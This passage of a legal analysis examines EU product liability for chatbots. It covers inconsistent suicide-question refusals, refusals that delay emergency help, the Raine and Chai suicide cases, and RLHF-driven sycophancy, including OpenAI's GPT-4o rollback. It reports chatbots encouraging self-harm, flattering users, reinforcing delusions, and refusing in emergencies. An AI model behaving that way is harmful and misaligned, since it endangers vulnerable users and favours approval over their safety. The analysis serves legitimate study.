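But the ruling does not decide product liability, because the judges applied the German Unfair Competition Act. The test under that Act is whether a business misled consumers in a way that could affect their decisions. Nobody was injured, and the association won an injunction and 260 euros in costs. The judges had no reason to consider whether the chatbot was a product or how safe it had to be. They allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not yet final in June, when Eckert (2026) published a summary of it by the lawyer Marian Klingebiel in *Liability for AI*.

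Klingebiel suggests that the principle behind the ruling, that whoever uses a chatbot is responsible for its output, may apply in other areas of law. But it is hard to apply under the Directive, which primarily makes the manufacturer liable. Aesthetify might count as a manufacturer, because Article 4(10) includes a company that has a product designed or made for it.

DLA Piper compares the ruling with a 2024 Canadian decision and sees signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like fixed text on a website. This helps the claimant in unfair competition law, because companies have always been responsible for what their websites say, but it could help the company under the Directive, because fixed text is information, which is not a product. The man in Munich needs the court to treat the chatbot's answer as the software's behaviour if he is to win compensation for a bleeding ulcer.

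## Unsafe advice and inconsistent refusals

The chatbot might tell the man in Munich the correct dose of ibuprofen without asking what else he takes, and he could end up in hospital because the ibuprofen interacts with another medicine. Article 7(1) concerns safety rather than accuracy, so the chatbot can be defective even though its answer was true, if the public is entitled to expect it to ask a question first, add a warning or decline to answer.

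A Californian lawsuit may concern advice of this kind. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. Doctors also write such schedules, so each step could have been medically ordinary but still dangerous for someone following it without a doctor.

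The exclusion reading is a little stronger here than for hallucinations, because a leaflet or an encyclopaedia often contains the same true sentence. But the claimant complains that the software gave the sentence to someone whose earlier messages showed it was dangerous for them, which a leaflet cannot do. A 2020 study by Wendehorst and Duller, cited by the European Law Institute, treats a person's foreseeable reaction to software as part of how the software operates, unless the software merely displayed the content.

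### What the public may expect from different chatbots

The Institute leaves it to national courts to decide whether the public is entitled to expect a chatbot not to encourage suicide or give advice on it. Encouragement is easy to judge, as in the Institute's example of the companion chatbot and the lonely user, but advice is harder because a nurse, a novelist and a worried parent may all have good reasons to ask about the same facts.

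A court could reasonably expect a general assistant to answer questions about statistics and prevention, but to give no details about methods once the user has shown signs of being at risk. The parties would then argue about how clear those signs must be.

A companion app invites people to confide in it, and this presentation raises expectations of safety. Saying that the characters are fictional is a poor defence if the company advertises the app to lonely people. Yet the evidence suggests that these apps are less safe than general chatbots. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which companion apps handled teenagers' crises worse and rarely offered crisis resources unprompted.

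If a service is intended for minors, their needs raise the standard further. A general chatbot's age rating may suggest that it is intended for them, even if its maker says otherwise. Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints mention that the company rated its app as suitable from age 12 or 13. The states use the ratings to argue that OpenAI misled parents about safety. A European claimant could use them to show that 13-year-olds are among the intended users.

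### How often chatbots answer dangerous questions

In August 2025, Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and colleagues published the best-known test of chatbots on questions about suicide. Thirteen mental health clinicians rated the risk of directly answering each of the test's 30 questions, from very low for national statistics to very high for requests for help with an attempt. According to 404 Media, the team put every question 100 times to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in October 2024, producing 9,000 answers. The team used developer access, which other companies use to build a model into their own apps.

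According to the summary in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), none of the three models answered a very-high-risk question directly, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. The models did not meaningfully distinguish between the levels of risk in between. Compared with ChatGPT, Claude had about twice the odds of giving a direct answer, and Gemini had less than a tenth.

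A newer version of a model can be less cautious than the one before it. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) put the 30 questions to three successive OpenAI models. GPT-5 answered 33.6% of the high-risk questions directly, GPT-5.1 78.8% and GPT-5.2 56.2%. On the very-high-risk questions the figures were 0%, 13.7% and 0.2%, and most of GPT-5.1's direct answers were to one question, which it answered directly 81% of the time. Most of these researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes a competing mental health chatbot, so they have a stake in how general chatbots compare with their own, but less of a stake in how OpenAI's versions compare with each other.

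Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, reported in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. In March 2026 they put the same questions to five newer models, 100 times each through developer access and 100 times each on the companies' own chat websites, and collected 30,000 answers. Through developer access, 24.8% of the answers to very-high-risk questions were direct, compared with 4.6% on the websites. For high-risk questions, the figures were 80.1% and 48.4%.

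In one of the high-risk questions, a user who felt they had exhausted all options asked whether suicide may be justified. The table shows how many of 100 identical attempts got a direct answer.

| Model | Developer access | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 43 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 3 |
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 94 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71 | 52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 | 3 |

A consistent model would score close to 0 or 100, but Gemini scored about 50 on its website. These scores don't measure the rate of harm, since a direct answer to this question could be a kind and well-argued no. The researchers did not grade how dangerous the answers were, and they tested only single messages in English.

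Models are similarly inconsistent on other dangerous subjects. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each under different settings. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the responses did not all fall into the same category (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). Responses were most consistent for requests about self-harm, though there were only 15 of these, and least consistent for requests for copyrighted text. Large commercial models may behave differently.

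### Why refusals vary

Some of the variation is due to chance. A model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next piece of text, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. If the opening words of a refusal and of an answer are about equally likely, a random draw decides between them, and the rest of the reply follows from that opening. At the highest temperature Larsen tested, 13% to 24% of requests got inconsistent treatment. At the lowest temperature, 5% to 12% did, though some of this apparent inconsistency came from errors by the AI system that graded the replies. Lowering the temperature is easy, but it can make a model give the same dangerous answer every time.

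A message's wording can affect how a model responds, because many of the examples used to train models to refuse contain obvious warning words. People in distress often write less plainly. Zuromski and colleagues review one study in which chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time to messages that only hinted at suicide, for instance by mentioning a serious setback before a question that looked factual. The reviewers consider indirect hints, spread over several messages, typical of how teenagers communicate.

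Language probably matters too. Developers have far more training examples in English than in Estonian or Maltese, so a model may recognise danger less reliably in those languages. The difference is hard to estimate because nearly all the evaluations come from English-speaking settings. Nothing in the Directive lowers the standard of safety for speakers of small languages, so English test results would be weak evidence for a company defending itself in Tallinn.

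Safeguards can also weaken in long conversations. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far. As the conversation grows, an early sign of risk makes up less of it, and the tone and patterns of recent messages influence the reply more. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which unsafe content increased as conversations went on. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. Most tests use a single message, so they probably miss this problem.

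### Whether a refusal shows that the maker could have prevented the harm

If a chatbot refuses a request on Monday and answers it on Tuesday, a claimant might argue that the company must have known of the danger and been able to prevent it. The claim about knowledge is mostly right, since companies seldom train a model to decline requests they consider harmless. But a claimant doesn't need to prove knowledge to prove a defect, so the company's knowledge matters mainly if it relies on the development-risk defence.

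The point about ability is more useful, at least under the comparison reading, but one refusal is weak evidence for it, because a model that recognises an explicit request may be unable to recognise a hint.

Comparing versions and forms of access gives better evidence. GPT-5 answered far fewer high-risk questions than GPT-5.1. All three of OpenAI's versions still answered every very-low-risk question and around 90% of the low-risk ones. Someone injured by GPT-5.1 could therefore argue that the company already had a more cautious model that was hardly less helpful. Article 7(3) would not prevent this argument, since the older model would serve only as evidence that a safer design was feasible. HealthDay quotes McBain proposing more training with feedback from clinicians, which a claimant could also present as a feasible alternative.

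The difference in safeguards between developer access and chat websites helps the claims of people harmed while using another company's app. Cantor and colleagues give the example of a child who tells a video game character about suicidal thoughts, when the game's developer has built no crisis response. If the child is harmed, the model's maker would say that it deliberately leaves safeguards to customers who buy developer access, and might blame the game's design. The child's parents could reply that the maker had a working safeguard and sold the model without it.

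Extra layers around a model do not always make a chatbot safer. ChatGPT gave direct answers to 1 of 600 very-high-risk questions through developer access and 35 of 600 on its website. A court would therefore need evidence about the specific safeguard the claimant says was missing.

The legal standard is the safety the public may expect, and a chatbot that always gives the dangerous answer falls further short of it than one that sometimes refuses. Companies can also object that the argument from inconsistent refusals punishes them for making a chatbot refuse at all, since one that never refuses can't be inconsistent. That objection would be serious only if inconsistency itself were the defect.

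### Whether a low overall rate of harm is a defence

A company may also argue that occasional lapses do not matter if its chatbot rarely causes harm overall. This argument can succeed under the comparison reading, but it fails under the behaviour reading if the harm came from behaviour the public need not accept at all, such as encouraging suicide.

The argument has a further weakness even under the comparison reading. A rate per answer can make the risk to one person look much smaller than it is, because people in a crisis may ask again and again. If each request has a chance p of getting a dangerous answer, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous answer in n requests is

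1 − (1 − p)^n

At a hypothetical rate of 2% dangerous answers, a user who makes 50 independent requests over several weeks has a 64% chance of receiving at least one. Requests within one conversation aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher if safeguards weaken as the conversation goes on, or lower if an early refusal makes later ones more likely. Either way, a court should ask how many vulnerable users receive a dangerous answer, as well as how many answers are dangerous.

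### Whether a safeguard is a product that prevents damage

Article 7(2)(i), the special rule for products "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", could help claimants when a model fails to refuse a request it should have refused. Preventing damage is the only purpose of a filter that detects suicidal messages, though it is not usually the main purpose of a chatbot.

The rule fits well if a specialist firm sells such a filter to app makers, because the filter is then a product in its own right. An app that its maker advertises for suicide prevention would probably qualify too.

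It is less clear whether the rule applies when a company builds the filter into its own chatbot, because the product on the market is then the chatbot. In one passage, the European Law Institute describes the new circumstances in Article 7(2) as including "specific product features intended to prevent harm", which would cover a built-in filter. But the article refers to a product whose "very purpose" is to prevent damage, and that is hard to stretch to a product with one protective feature among many, such as a car with airbags.

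The claimant may not lose much if the court takes the narrow view, because a chatbot whose filter fails can still be defective under the general test, just as a car whose airbags fail can be. Even if the special rule applies, it only adds a circumstance for the court to weigh, so a filter that misses one disguised message in ten thousand isn't automatically defective.

### When refusing is itself dangerous

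Over-refusal is seldom a defect, because the Directive covers safety, not fitness for use. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which chatbots refused even to define suicide. Slingshot AI's chatbot, Ash, directly answered only about 1 in 20 very-low-risk questions. A student who needs those answers for an essay has suffered no damage listed in Article 6, though she may have a complaint under consumer or contract law if she paid for the service.

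The main exception is a refusal to help in an emergency. Suppose a woman finds her friend unconscious beside an empty packet of tablets and asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot replies only that it can't discuss overdoses. She loses ten minutes, and her friend suffers brain damage that earlier treatment would have prevented. The Directive gives a claim to any natural person injured by a defective product, even if, like the friend, they never used it.

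If the chatbot is part of a first-aid app, Article 7(2)(i) applies because the app failed to serve its purpose. The Institute says its distinction between safety and usefulness has one exception, and it probably means this rule.

The maker of a general assistant can argue that the tablets caused the danger and its product merely failed to remove it. That argument is good for most products, because people don't expect them to save lives. It is weaker for a chatbot that people foreseeably consult in emergencies, especially if the company advertises it for health questions, because a bare refusal can delay the call for an ambulance. A refusal that tells her to ring 112, the European emergency number, would probably be safe enough.

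The studies do not show how often chatbots fail people in this way. On its website, Grok gave no direct answer in 200 attempts at two questions seeking advice about suicidal thoughts, though it answered both every time through developer access. But Cantor and colleagues count a reply that only redirects the user to a helpline as indirect, so Grok may still have offered help. Elbarbary and colleagues report that none of 29 commercial chatbots in another study met the criteria for an adequate response to a suicidal crisis. According to Zuromski and colleagues, most of those 29 offered emergency resources but often got the details wrong. If a chatbot gives someone a helpline number that does not work, the legal claim is about a false statement, and the company can't describe the error as mere unhelpfulness.

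### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The best-known lawsuit over a chatbot's answers about suicide is *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed it in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, the day McBain's study came out. They allege that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide, discouraged him from confiding in them and offered to write a suicide note.

The family is suing for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Under strict liability, the family argues that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026), a test that resembles Article 7(1). The family also says that OpenAI has technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by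 Suicide*, 2025). This comparison helps show that OpenAI could interrupt a conversation, but not that it could reliably tell which ones to interrupt, because a request for song lyrics is easier to recognise than signs of despair in a teenager's messages.

In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It blamed misuse, pointing out that its terms bar minors from using the service without a parent's consent and bar anyone from using it for self-harm. It added that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

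Under the Directive, the terms of use would do little for OpenAI, because it is foreseeable that teenagers will ignore them. The 100 warnings are a better defence, but they also help the parents. They suggest that the software recognised the danger again and again, and the parents' complaint is that it carried on regardless. (A court would still have to decide how a death by the victim's own act affects causation.)

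A single San Francisco court now handles the pretrial stage of *Raine* and similar suits, which the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) groups as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October, lawyers filed four more suits, which they expect to be added to the proceeding. No court is yet known to have ruled on whether ChatGPT was defective.

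### The Belgian case and claims in Europe

A similar death occurred earlier in Europe. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a father of two in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a character on the companion app Chai. He was deeply anxious about climate change. His widow, who showed the newspaper the conversations, believed he would still be alive without them. After the death became public, Chai added a message that directs users who discuss suicide to sources of help.

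No lawsuit over his death is publicly known. In June 2026 the European Law Institute expected cases like the American ones to reach European courts, but named none. No claim for an injury from a chatbot's answers appears to have reached an EU court.

If the same thing happened with an app released after 8 December 2026, Article 5(2) would let the widow bring any claim she inherited from her husband under Belgian law. She would sue the app's maker, because the developers of GPT-J, the open model behind Chai's chatbot, gave the model away for free and would probably be exempt.

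She could argue that the public is entitled to expect a companion app not to encourage a desperate man, and cite the conversations as evidence. The message Chai added afterwards would help her under the comparison reading because it suggests that a basic safeguard was available and cheap, but it would not prove that such a message would have saved him. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, none of whom reported using the crisis lines the chatbots recommended.

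## Sycophancy: agreement that harms the user

In the sycophantic version of the warfarin case, the man in Munich calls his doctor a worrier and the chatbot praises him for knowing his own body. The reply may contain no false statements about either drug, but it is dangerous because it supports a decision he was already inclined to make. The exclusion reading is weak here, as it is for other advice tailored to the user. It is harder to say whether the company could have trained this tendency out of the model, and whether sycophancy causes the kinds of harm the Directive covers.

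### How training on approval produces agreement

After pretraining, developers commonly have a model write several answers to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers by how much people will like them. Developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how this can turn a slight bias into a strong one. When a user states a false belief, some of the model's possible answers agree and others correct it. Raters may favour agreement because it sounds kinder, or because they share the misconception. The reward model then gives agreeing answers higher scores, and training raises their probability exponentially with the score. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers get one score and all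 correcting answers another,

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × gap)

Here the gap is how much higher the agreeing answers score, and β is how hard training pushes the model towards high scores. If a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time before this stage and the gap is 1, it will agree 54% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2, even though the raters' bias is the same in both cases.

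The effect nearly disappears if the model almost never agreed beforehand. A model that reliably says warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together should therefore be fairly safe from it. The remark about the worrying doctor is riskier because it has no textbook answer.

Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score answers to many questions that contained a user's mistake. Each question had 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. For 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, so training on approval does not always increase sycophancy.

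### Why this looks like a design choice

A company can produce a sycophantic model without intending or expecting to. But it chooses whose approval to measure, how much weight to give it and how strongly to train the model towards it, and every user gets the resulting model. Product liability law therefore treats sycophancy as a matter of design, and under the comparison reading the claimant has to look for a better design.

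Shapira and colleagues propose that the developer subtract a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. They prove that this is the smallest change to the trained model that would do so. They have not tested it on a deployed system, though they cite a 2024 experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

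The company would reply that the method needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because endorsement can be implicit. A model trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to exploit its errors. This is a fair objection to a claim that the company could have eliminated sycophancy, but it is weaker if the claimant argues only that the company should not have increased it.

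### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that accidentally made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI's unusually detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

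The updated model flattered people, but OpenAI also describes it as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

OpenAI's pre-release tests had mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, as one would expect of a sycophantic model. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results and released the update.

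By Sunday 27 April it was clear that this had been a mistake. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May it promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over behaviour problems even if users liked the model.

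Rolling back the update did not solve the whole problem. Graders' notes in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, describe GPT-4o claiming to be conscious and reinforcing a user's delusions. The notes on GPT-5 are more mixed. In one conversation it calmed the user down, and in another it redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. *DelusionEval* (2026) points out that earlier tests of this kind did not use real users' conversations, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

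### What a withdrawal shows

If a company released and withdrew a similar update in 2027, Article 7(2)(g) would require a court to take into account any recall or "other relevant intervention relating to product safety", whether by an authority or a company. The company might argue that the withdrawal was not a safety intervention because it only corrected an annoying style. OpenAI could hardly have argued this about its own update, since in its second account it named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as safety concerns.

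Under Recital 34, the court cannot presume a defect just because of the withdrawal. This is sensible, because otherwise a company that suspects a danger would have a reason to leave the product in use. But the court can still draw ordinary conclusions from what happened.

The most useful conclusion for a claimant is that a safer version existed. The company had been running it days earlier and could restore it within a day, so cost is a weak defence. Under the comparison reading, this is strong evidence that a safer design was feasible, and Article 7(3) does not exclude it.

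The withdrawal matters less under the behaviour reading. It suggests that the company found the behaviour unacceptable, but a cautious company may withdraw a product that was safe enough for the public. The withdrawal also can't prove that the update injured any particular person, and it does little to support a claim by someone who was hurt a month before the update.

A claimant could also cite the company's published explanation of the withdrawal, in which it said that testers had doubts and that nobody had measured the problem. Recital 34 limits what a court may infer from the withdrawal itself, but not what it may infer from the explanation.

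### What experiments show about users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 11 models it tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. Those who used the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to make amends. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may be due to criticism making people humbler.

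*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, and found smaller effects. For three weeks, 1,364 participants discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives afterwards than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation), but they did not spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, participants who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who talked to a neutral one.

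The best evidence in companies' favour comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 participants decisions to make, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to an especially sycophantic one and some to none. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, its users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than such participants did without a chatbot, apparently because they also learned something useful. The especially sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect but did not drive people significantly further apart than no chatbot. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected chatbots to drive people apart.

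A company could use this result under a test that weighs total risks against total benefits. It would help less against a claimant who became psychotic, because an average over ordinary participants can hide severe harm to a few, and none of the 30 decisions involved a delusion or a suicidal thought.

Studies of dependence are also less conclusive than the public debate suggests. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues where the experimental conditions made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but lonely people may chat more. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), using a chatbot for companionship did not directly predict lower well-being later, although according to the paper's title there was an indirect effect through reduced contact with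 other people.

### Delusions, dependence and self-harm in clinical records

Hospital records describe injuries closer to those a court would see. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at an American medical centre. They found 28 whose psychosis had apparently worsened through chatbot use. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and to have triggered symptoms in someone previously healthy in only three.

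Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode. Doctors recorded 24 of the cases after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, but far more people were using chatbots by then. Bergson and colleagues say their study cannot establish causation. The true number of cases could be higher, since a chatbot appears in the notes only if somebody mentions it.

A Danish study covered nearly 54,000 patients. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the study mainly found worsened delusions, along with possible worsening of mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Futurism reports that 181 patient notes mentioned chatbots and that dozens of patients seemed to have got worse.

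Reports on single patients are more detailed, but they often point to other causes as well. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but whose mania was due to drugs. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings with a chatbot after doctors had diagnosed his psychosis. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, some of which suggested that she had supernatural powers. When she reached hospital, she also had a fever and had not slept for a week.

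Case reports can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone in the early stages of mania sleeps little and talks a lot, so heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of the illness as well as a cause. Case reports also don't show how many people in the same state got a sensible answer and never came to a doctor's attention. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles, of which 36 were about dependence and only seven about psychosis. It treats press reports and lawsuit allegations as neither representative nor proof of causation.

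If the messages survive, though, a case report can be good evidence of what the chatbot wrote. Under the behaviour reading, a court could find from the messages alone that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot not to tell a 13-year-old that she has supernatural powers. Causation would still be in dispute.

### Which of these harms count

The table shows which possible consequences of a chatbot agreeing too readily with a user would count as damage under the Directive, which covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised.

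| Outcome | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A psychotic or manic episode that needs treatment | Yes |
| A diagnosed depressive disorder | Yes, if serious enough |
| Suicide or self-injury | Yes, as death or personal injury |
| A seizure after the user stops taking epilepsy medicine | Yes, as personal injury |
| Compulsive chatbot use | Only with certified damage to health |
| Belief in a special mission, without a diagnosis | Probably not |
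| Loneliness or ordinary distress | No |
| A ruined friendship or a resignation the user regrets | No |

A claimant can rely on an ordinary diagnosis, such as bipolar disorder with psychotic features, which seven of Bergson's 28 patients had. The claimant does not need a diagnosis of "AI psychosis", and *The Parallel Consultation* notes that no such diagnosis exists.

Dependence is harder to classify. Recital 21 refers to the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which includes gambling and gaming disorders but has no entry for chatbot dependence. A doctor might diagnose it under the residual category for other addictive behaviours. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes spirals in which users lose sleep, withdraw from other people or have "spiritual awakening" experiences, and notes that these spirals are not recognised as mental illness. Many of these users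 would have no claim, however harmful the chatbot's behaviour was.

Whether the Directive covers lost money depends on how the user lost it. If a chatbot praises a hopeless business plan and the user invests his savings in it, he has suffered pure economic loss, which is not covered. If the chatbot's encouragement worsens a diagnosed manic episode and he spends his savings during it, he could argue that the loss results from a personal injury, and Article 6(2) covers material losses of that kind.

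The experiments measured stubbornness, reluctance to apologise and slightly lower satisfaction with friends, none of which the Directive covers. It does cover psychosis and suicide, but the evidence that sycophancy causes them is much weaker. A claimant will therefore need strong evidence from the individual case.

### American lawsuits over sycophantic design

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California. Four concern people who died by suicide, and in the other three the plaintiffs say ChatGPT harmed their mental health. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, and designed it to keep people talking.

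One of the plaintiffs, Allan Brooks, is a Canadian with no history of mental illness who came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He says the episode damaged his finances and reputation and caused him emotional harm. Under the Directive, he would first need a medical certificate of psychological damage.

In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman from Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. Under the Directive, her heirs could claim compensation even though she had not used the chatbot and it was her son who killed her, but they would have to prove the defect and its role in her death.

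As in *Raine*, no court is known to have ruled on the alleged defect.

A jury has, however, accepted a similar argument about social media. In the 2026 case *K.G.M.*, Los Angeles jurors found Meta and YouTube liable over the design of their platforms and for failing to warn users, and found that this was a substantial factor in the claimant's harm. The European Law Institute notes that TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, and that *K.G.M.* is a test case among more than 1,900 lawsuits.

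The verdict shows that a jury can treat features that hold people's attention as a defect in their own right. Claimants against social media companies have reason to focus on these features because American law gives platforms broad immunity for what other people post. That immunity is less useful to a chatbot's maker, whose own software writes the replies.

The verdict is a weak guide to European law. The claims combined strict liability with negligence, and a European judge would have to explain why the design fell short of what the public may expect. Many of the harms alleged in the American social media cases, such as anxiety and loss of enjoyment of life, might also fall below the Directive's threshold.

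### The defence that users want warmth

Companies can reply that people like agreeable chatbots and often benefit from them. There is good evidence that people like them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

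*CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to emotionally dependent users, cites research in which chatbots relieved loneliness about as well as human contact did. It also cites a 2024 survey in which some users of the companion app Replika said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. A court that weighs risks against benefits should count the benefits to these users, just as it should count the benefits to those whom a chatbot persuades to see a doctor.

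But popularity does not determine what safety the public is entitled to expect. People also liked the GPT-4o update when they tried it. And users like only so much agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants rated an especially sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

The defence also treats warmth and agreement as the same thing. Cheng and colleagues varied them separately and found that agreement changed people's judgement of a conflict whether the reply was friendly or machine-like. A chatbot can sympathise with the man in Munich about his back and still tell him not to take the ibuprofen. Separating the two in training may be harder, because three of the researchers who ran the three-week trial also found that training models to sound warmer made them more likely to confirm false beliefs. A company could cite that finding to argue that a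 safer design would have made its chatbot colder.

Under the comparison reading, the court would then have to decide which disadvantages of a colder chatbot count. Users' lost comfort does. It is less clear that the company's lost revenue should, although the German airbag ruling lets judges consider how a safety measure affects sales. If customers return partly because the chatbot approves of everything they do, counting the revenue from those visits would make the most harmful flattery the easiest to defend. A court could avoid this by counting only what users themselves lose, and by considering a narrower change, such as a chatbot that stays warm in general but stops agreeing when a user describes a delusion or plans to stop taking medicine. Under the behaviour reading, the company's argument is weaker, because few people would say that the public must accept a chatbot that encourages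 a psychotic user's delusions because other users enjoy its company.

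## Whether the maker could have known: the development-risk defence and later updates

If a court finds the chatbot defective because it praised the man in Munich for ignoring his doctor, the company can still avoid paying by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect. This development-risk defence, in Article 11(1)(e) of the 2024 Directive, will probably fail for hallucination and sycophancy, which researchers documented years ago. It has a better chance with behaviours that nobody has seen yet. Models that change after release raise separate problems of timing.

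### What the company has to prove

The company has to show that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under recital 52, this means the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the company itself knew. A small start-up therefore faces the same standard as Google. If a doctoral student has published a paper describing the defect, the start-up can't defend itself by proving that none of its engineers had read it. Because the company bears the burden of proof, the defence fails if the evidence is evenly balanced.

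The defence was controversial from the start. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, traces it to thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany from 1957 that caused malformations in about 4,000 babies there. The European Commission's 1976 proposal would have made manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, and in 1979 the European Parliament proposed to exempt them from this liability. As a compromise, the 1985 Directive included the defence but let each member state remove it.

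### The British case on accessible knowledge

The leading judgment on this defence is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), case C-300/95. The British statute gave a company the defence if "a producer of products of the same description" could not have been expected to discover the defect. The Commission argued that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a company could win by showing it had taken its industry's usual precautions.

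The judges largely agreed with the Commission about what the defence means. The test is the most advanced knowledge in any sector, not just the industry's own practices and safety standards, and the law presumes that the company has this knowledge. For a chatbot's maker, a psychiatrist's paper on delusions may therefore matter as much as a computer scientist's. The Commission still lost, because it had relied on selected words in the British statute and could not cite any British ruling that misapplied them.

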